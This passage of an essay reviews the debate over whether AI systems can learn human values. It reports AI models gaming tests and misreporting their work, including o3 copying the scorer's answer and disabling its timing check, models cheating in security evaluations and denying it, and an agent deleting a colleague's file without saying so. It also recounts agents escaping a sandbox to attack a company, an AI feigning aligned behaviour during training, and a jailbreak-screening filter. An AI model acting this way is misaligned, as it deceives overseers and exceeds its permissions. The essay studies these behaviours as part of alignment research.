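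Goertzel, whom Sotala quotes, makes the opposing claim that a system consistently taught human values as it develops to human-level intelligence will very likely act on them when it reaches that level, provided it has little computing power beyond what it needs to meet its teachers' requests. Even if this is true, it covers only the period before Armstrong's danger begins. Sotala thought the disagreement was still open. He had once implied that humanity's brightest minds would very probably fail to solve the problem even if they all worked on it, but by 2015 he thought that some of them would probably solve it if they were careful.

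### A role for philosophy without a finished theory

Most of this dispute concerns whether a machine would take on values that people already have. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent LessWrong contributor, was more worried about questions that people have not settled for themselves. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, from early 2019, he argued that a good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many hard philosophical questions. He knew of five ways to get them:

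1. People solve all the important problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI so that it can solve the problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to do the work.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI but before space colonization, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking, perhaps with help from AIs.
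5. AIs remain open to correction by their users, and enough users care about philosophy to get the answers eventually, without disaster in the meantime.

Only the first of the five routes requires writing everything down in advance, which is what Goertzel thought Armstrong was proposing. The third resembles the upbringing Goertzel had in mind for a machine, except that the machine would learn how to think about values and could then correct its teachers. Wei Dai thought something would probably go wrong on any of the five, so the alternatives did not reassure him.

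One commenter dismissed the list as an argument from lack of imagination. Physicists, the commenter pointed out, had built an extraordinarily precise theory of electromagnetism on mathematics that is still inconsistent, and AI researchers might similarly make adequate progress without resolving the philosophy. Another asked whether a pretty good future needed so many answers. Wei Dai granted there was a significant chance of getting lucky, but didn't want to rely on it.

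The longest exchange was with a newsletter writer who favoured the fifth route. The writer argued that if the AI accepts correction, people can use it to help with the philosophy later. Wei Dai replied that the AI might corrupt its users' values before then, even unintentionally, just by asking them questions. He also expected developers to invest more in technical than in philosophical ability, because the market would pay more for it. AI could then widen the gap between what people can do and their understanding of what they ought to do.

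## Where the two sides part, and what today's AI systems show

Almost all of this argument took place before anyone could give a computer an order in plain English and watch what it did. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, now routinely follow such orders to write software and carry out tasks online. Their behaviour is evidence about some things that Armstrong and his critics could only imagine.

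### Must values be written out?

Armstrong thought people would have to state the limits on a machine's behaviour completely and without error. The companies that build language models have not done this. They first train a model to predict text, which teaches it a great deal about what people like, fear and forbid, and then they reward it for good answers. If someone asks such a model to reduce their spam, it suggests a better filter, without having to be told not to kill the spammers.

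MIRI's researchers ought to find this encouraging, argued Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett, then at the research group Epoch, based his case on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year. It generally did what he meant, even when his words said something else, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He distinguished three achievements:

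- an AI that understands what people value
- a usable test of outcomes, which people can consult to learn whether an outcome is good or bad
- an AI that wants to bring the good outcomes about

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. But he remembered MIRI treating the usable test as a separate hard problem. He quoted Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, as writing that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares had described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and had called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett thought GPT-4 already judged outcomes nearly as well as an average person, and he didn't expect the next few generations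 of AI to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

His argument applies to *Smarter Than Us* at least as well as to MIRI's own papers, because Armstrong had said the job required nearly all of moral philosophy.

Yudkowsky replied beneath the post that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hidden complexity of wishes mattered because a complicated goal is harder to put into a machine's preferences than a simple one, even when the machine's picture of the world already contains it. One participant suggested getting round this by giving the machine a very short goal, which was to ask GPT what is good and do that. Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short and solves nothing. Another commenter called the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while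 a language model could be part of the machine's own thinking.

A better objection is that a test which works for ordinary questions may fail when a powerful machine searches for whatever scores highest on it. Soares made a similar point in the same discussion. He thought the hard part was finding concepts that remain worth pursuing when a machine optimizes for them this strongly, and that good answers to everyday dilemmas don't provide them. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model judges plans correctly except for one in a million, a terrible plan that it rates as wonderful. A person who asks it about ten plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting such an error. But a machine that searches ten million plans for the best rating will find about ten of these errors, and they will be at the top of its list. Armstrong's happiness survey has the same flaw, although it is a much worse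 test than this model.

Barnett was right that people can get sensible help with ordinary tasks without a written list of values, but his argument doesn't show that a system far more capable than a language model could safely optimize for that model's judgments.

Developers do write some guidance in ordinary language. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) introduces the latest version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Such a document would have been useless to the machines in Armstrong's stories, because following it requires a rough understanding of what "harm"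 and "care" mean, which language models already have.

OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version of its Model Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thought that several considerations already settled the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples would not teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which matter most to Armstrong's argument.

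### Does understanding bring motivation?

Armstrong's spam filter understands what its programmers meant and kills everyone anyway. For years the real examples of specification gaming, or meeting the letter of a task in a way its author did not intend, were much less sinister. In the best-known example, from 2016, an AI with no concept of a race played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* by going in circles and hitting targets for points, and it never finished the race.

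METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases that ignorance does not explain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave models automatically scored programming and AI research tasks. It had tested the tasks on people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics chip. Instead of doing the calculation, its program searched the scoring system for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another run, o3 redefined what "equal" meant so that any answer it gave would match the right one.

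This was rare on HCAST, METR's broad set of software tasks, where METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs, and on one task o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suspected this was partly because o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. Harder tasks or differences in the software o3 worked through could also explain the gap. METR warned that it had probably missed some cases.

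METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics chip task followed the user's intention. It answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so it did not always recognise what it was doing. METR also added instructions to one task, such as not to cheat or to solve the problem in the intended way, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. It may have noticed that the scenario was artificial, and METR acknowledged that models might treat its tests as a kind of game. People who took the same tests were paid according to their scores. METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way, although they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

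These results support Armstrong's claim that a machine can know what people want and do something else. But o3 was not following its orders literally, since it would then have obeyed the instruction not to cheat. It also wasn't collecting any reward, because METR's scores did not feed back into its training. METR's explanation is that OpenAI's training had rewarded similar tricks and o3 kept using them. Its motivation therefore came from what training had rewarded, not from a goal anyone had written down.

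Armstrong also expected a dangerous machine to hide its tendencies, but o3 described its tricks openly, even in the comments in its code. METR thought this openness was useful but could easily disappear. If developers punish a model whenever they catch it cheating, they also reward it for cheating in ways they can't detect. A model could therefore learn to hide its cheating without ever reasoning, as Armstrong's machine does, that its makers would otherwise turn it off.

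Adding explicit limits to the instructions has worked better in some later tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs checked individually. Models cheated in 33.0% of cases without a warning, and in 8.5% with the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. But four models cheated more after a warning, and cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the testing system, much as ruling out one bad outcome leaves others open in Yudkowsky's burning-building story.

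Models do not always admit to cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding it in every one of its capability evaluations. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden strings of text by exploiting security flaws in simulated systems, and all five tried to get round the rules. GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop reported that the models failed to acknowledge their cheating and, when a user challenged them, called it wrong less than half the time, whereas o3 had admitted it ten times out of ten. Some models may not have seen their shortcuts as violations. If so, the shortcuts are evidence of poor understanding, and Armstrong's distinction doesn't apply to those models.

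The AISI researchers also found no connection between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated, and attributed the differences to training. A comparison of how agents handle ordinary tasks points the same way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of a security company's tests, covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the full range:

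| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Still, two of the strongest models available are among those that cheat least, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so more capable models evidently do not have to cheat more. This counts against a simple reading of Armstrong, in which a goal becomes more dangerous as the machine pursuing it becomes more capable, though he could reply that the developers had also changed the goal.

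In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which closely resembles Armstrong's examples, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Any employee would assume that freeing up space does not include destroying a colleague's work.

In July 2026, by Faisal's account, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Nobody had asked them to attack another company. This is the closest thing yet to the murderous spam filter, because capable machines given an ordinary goal, to get a high score, pursued it in a way their makers would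 obviously have forbidden.

Today's systems are still far from superintelligence. Gray Swan and METR measured whether models take shortcuts on tasks that last hours at most, in settings where a shortcut could raise a score or get around an obstacle. They did not measure whether a model has a lasting goal of its own, or whether it would seek power to protect one. METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign, because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways and someone could fix them. Armstrong's catastrophe depends on a machine that nobody can correct, and a cheating rate, high or low, is weak evidence of how such a machine would behave. A low rate is also less reassuring if training against cheating can teach models to hide it.

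### Can values be learned reliably?

If a model's motivation comes from training, Goertzel's proposal to raise a machine well looks more relevant than it did in 2014, and so does the question of what a machine actually learns from its teachers. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann worked on part of that question in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), where they asked whether a machine could work out what people want just by watching what they do.

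The difficulty is that people make mistakes. Someone who loses a chess game presumably wanted to win, so an observer who treats every action as a success will get their goals wrong. The observer has to divide behaviour into two parts, a goal and a way of choosing actions in light of that goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. Only the behaviour is visible. Suppose a woman is offered tea or coffee and takes the tea. At least three explanations fit:

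| Explanation | Value of tea to her | Value of coffee to her | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| Perfectly perverse, likes coffee | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Has no preference | 0 | 0 | Takes tea out of habit |

Watching her for longer does not help. If *R* is the value she places on each option, the option with the highest *R* always has the lowest −*R*, so a perverse agent with the goal −*R* will make the same choices as a rational one with the goal *R* for its whole life. A machine that picked the wrong explanation would treat this woman's choices as mistakes and serve her coffee forever.

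Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, does not solve the problem. The perverse explanation is only slightly more complicated than the rational one, since it just reverses both the person's goals and the way they pursue them. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, for example that a person wants exactly what they do at every moment and never makes a mistake. A true account of a human being would have to include a long list of biases, lapses and confusions, so an observer who prefers simplicity is less likely to choose it. To work out what a person wants, the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which cannot be learned from behaviour.

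People make such assumptions about one another all the time and mostly agree on them, so nobody seriously wonders whether the tea drinker is perverse. Language models pick up the same assumptions from text, in which people regret their choices, give advice and explain what they were trying to do. The theorem still holds, because writing is behaviour too and a perverse author could have written every word of it. But it shows only that values can't be learned without any assumptions, not that suitable assumptions are hard to provide. Developers provide some whenever they tell a model why an answer was bad. Under Goertzel's plan, a machine's upbringing would therefore depend on assumptions that its teachers may not know they are making.

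Experiments at Anthropic suggest that reasons do help. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) used older versions of the company's model Claude to test which kinds of training carry over to new situations. A model trained directly on cases like those in a test scored better on the test but no better in separate audits, so it had learned something narrower than the intended values. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why, also helped. The comparison with the 2018 paper is loose, but there too, examples of correct behaviour did not settle the reasons behind it.

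Anthropic has not concluded from this that the problem is solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey of the team that studies the inner workings of Claude wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since a method can work much better than the alternatives and still fail in many places. For now, developers have to test whether the training carries over to each new situation, and they can't do that for situations that only a superintelligence would bring about.

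In the discussion of Barnett's post, Bensinger gave a general reason to expect trouble here. He wrote that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because an error about chemistry will spoil its predictions and training will correct it. But a machine with the wrong values can predict the world as well as one with the right values. One commenter answered that training can correct anything its designers choose to penalize, including bad values. This is true of bad values that show up as bad behaviour during training. Bensinger's example was an AI that is trained to make as many diamonds as possible but wants to calculate digits of pi. If it realises that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants, it will make diamonds throughout its training, and nothing will correct its values.

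That is a different worry from the one in *Smarter Than Us*, where the machine pursues exactly the goal its programmers wrote, but they wrote the wrong one. MIRI's researchers had discussed both for years, but their popular examples were mostly about badly written goals. Bensinger admitted in the same discussion that they should have been more explicit about the other problem, which the field calls inner alignment. He also said the point of the cauldron story was that even a small task is hard to turn into a goal that a machine can maximize without serious side effects, and denied that the story had ever been about a machine that misunderstands English.

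By 2025 the emphasis had changed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody writes a modern AI's goals. Engineers grow it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are good, and they don't know what goals it ends up with. The book's main analogy is with evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food, yet people now enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. A superintelligence might have similarly odd versions of the preferences its makers tried to give it, and satisfy them in ways that leave no room for people.

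This version of the argument survives Barnett's criticism, because a model that describes human values well can still acquire different ones in training. It also fits o3's behaviour better than a story about literal orders does. The analogy with evolution is less convincing as a forecast, because developers can inspect a model and retrain it if they find the equivalent of our taste for sweeteners, and evolution had no way to do either. The conclusion that everyone dies also depends on the claim that slightly wrong values lead to an outcome worth almost nothing. Armstrong's book made the same claim about the fragility of value, and it is no better established for goals a machine learns than for goals a person writes.

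Armstrong does not seem to have published a verdict on *Smarter Than Us*, but his approach to the problem changed. His 2019 research agenda, *Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*, proposed a procedure in place of a finished moral theory. The procedure would collect a person's many existing preferences, including partial and contradictory ones, and combine them by fixed rules. In 2022 he and Rebecca Gorman co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on how an AI should extend the goals it has learned to situations unlike those in its training. *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* describes a safeguard for chatbots that the two tried out that December. They told a language model to imagine that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky, with a strong concern for security, and to judge whether each message was safe to pass on to a chatbot. The instructions were a few sentences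 of English and relied on the model to identify what was dangerous.
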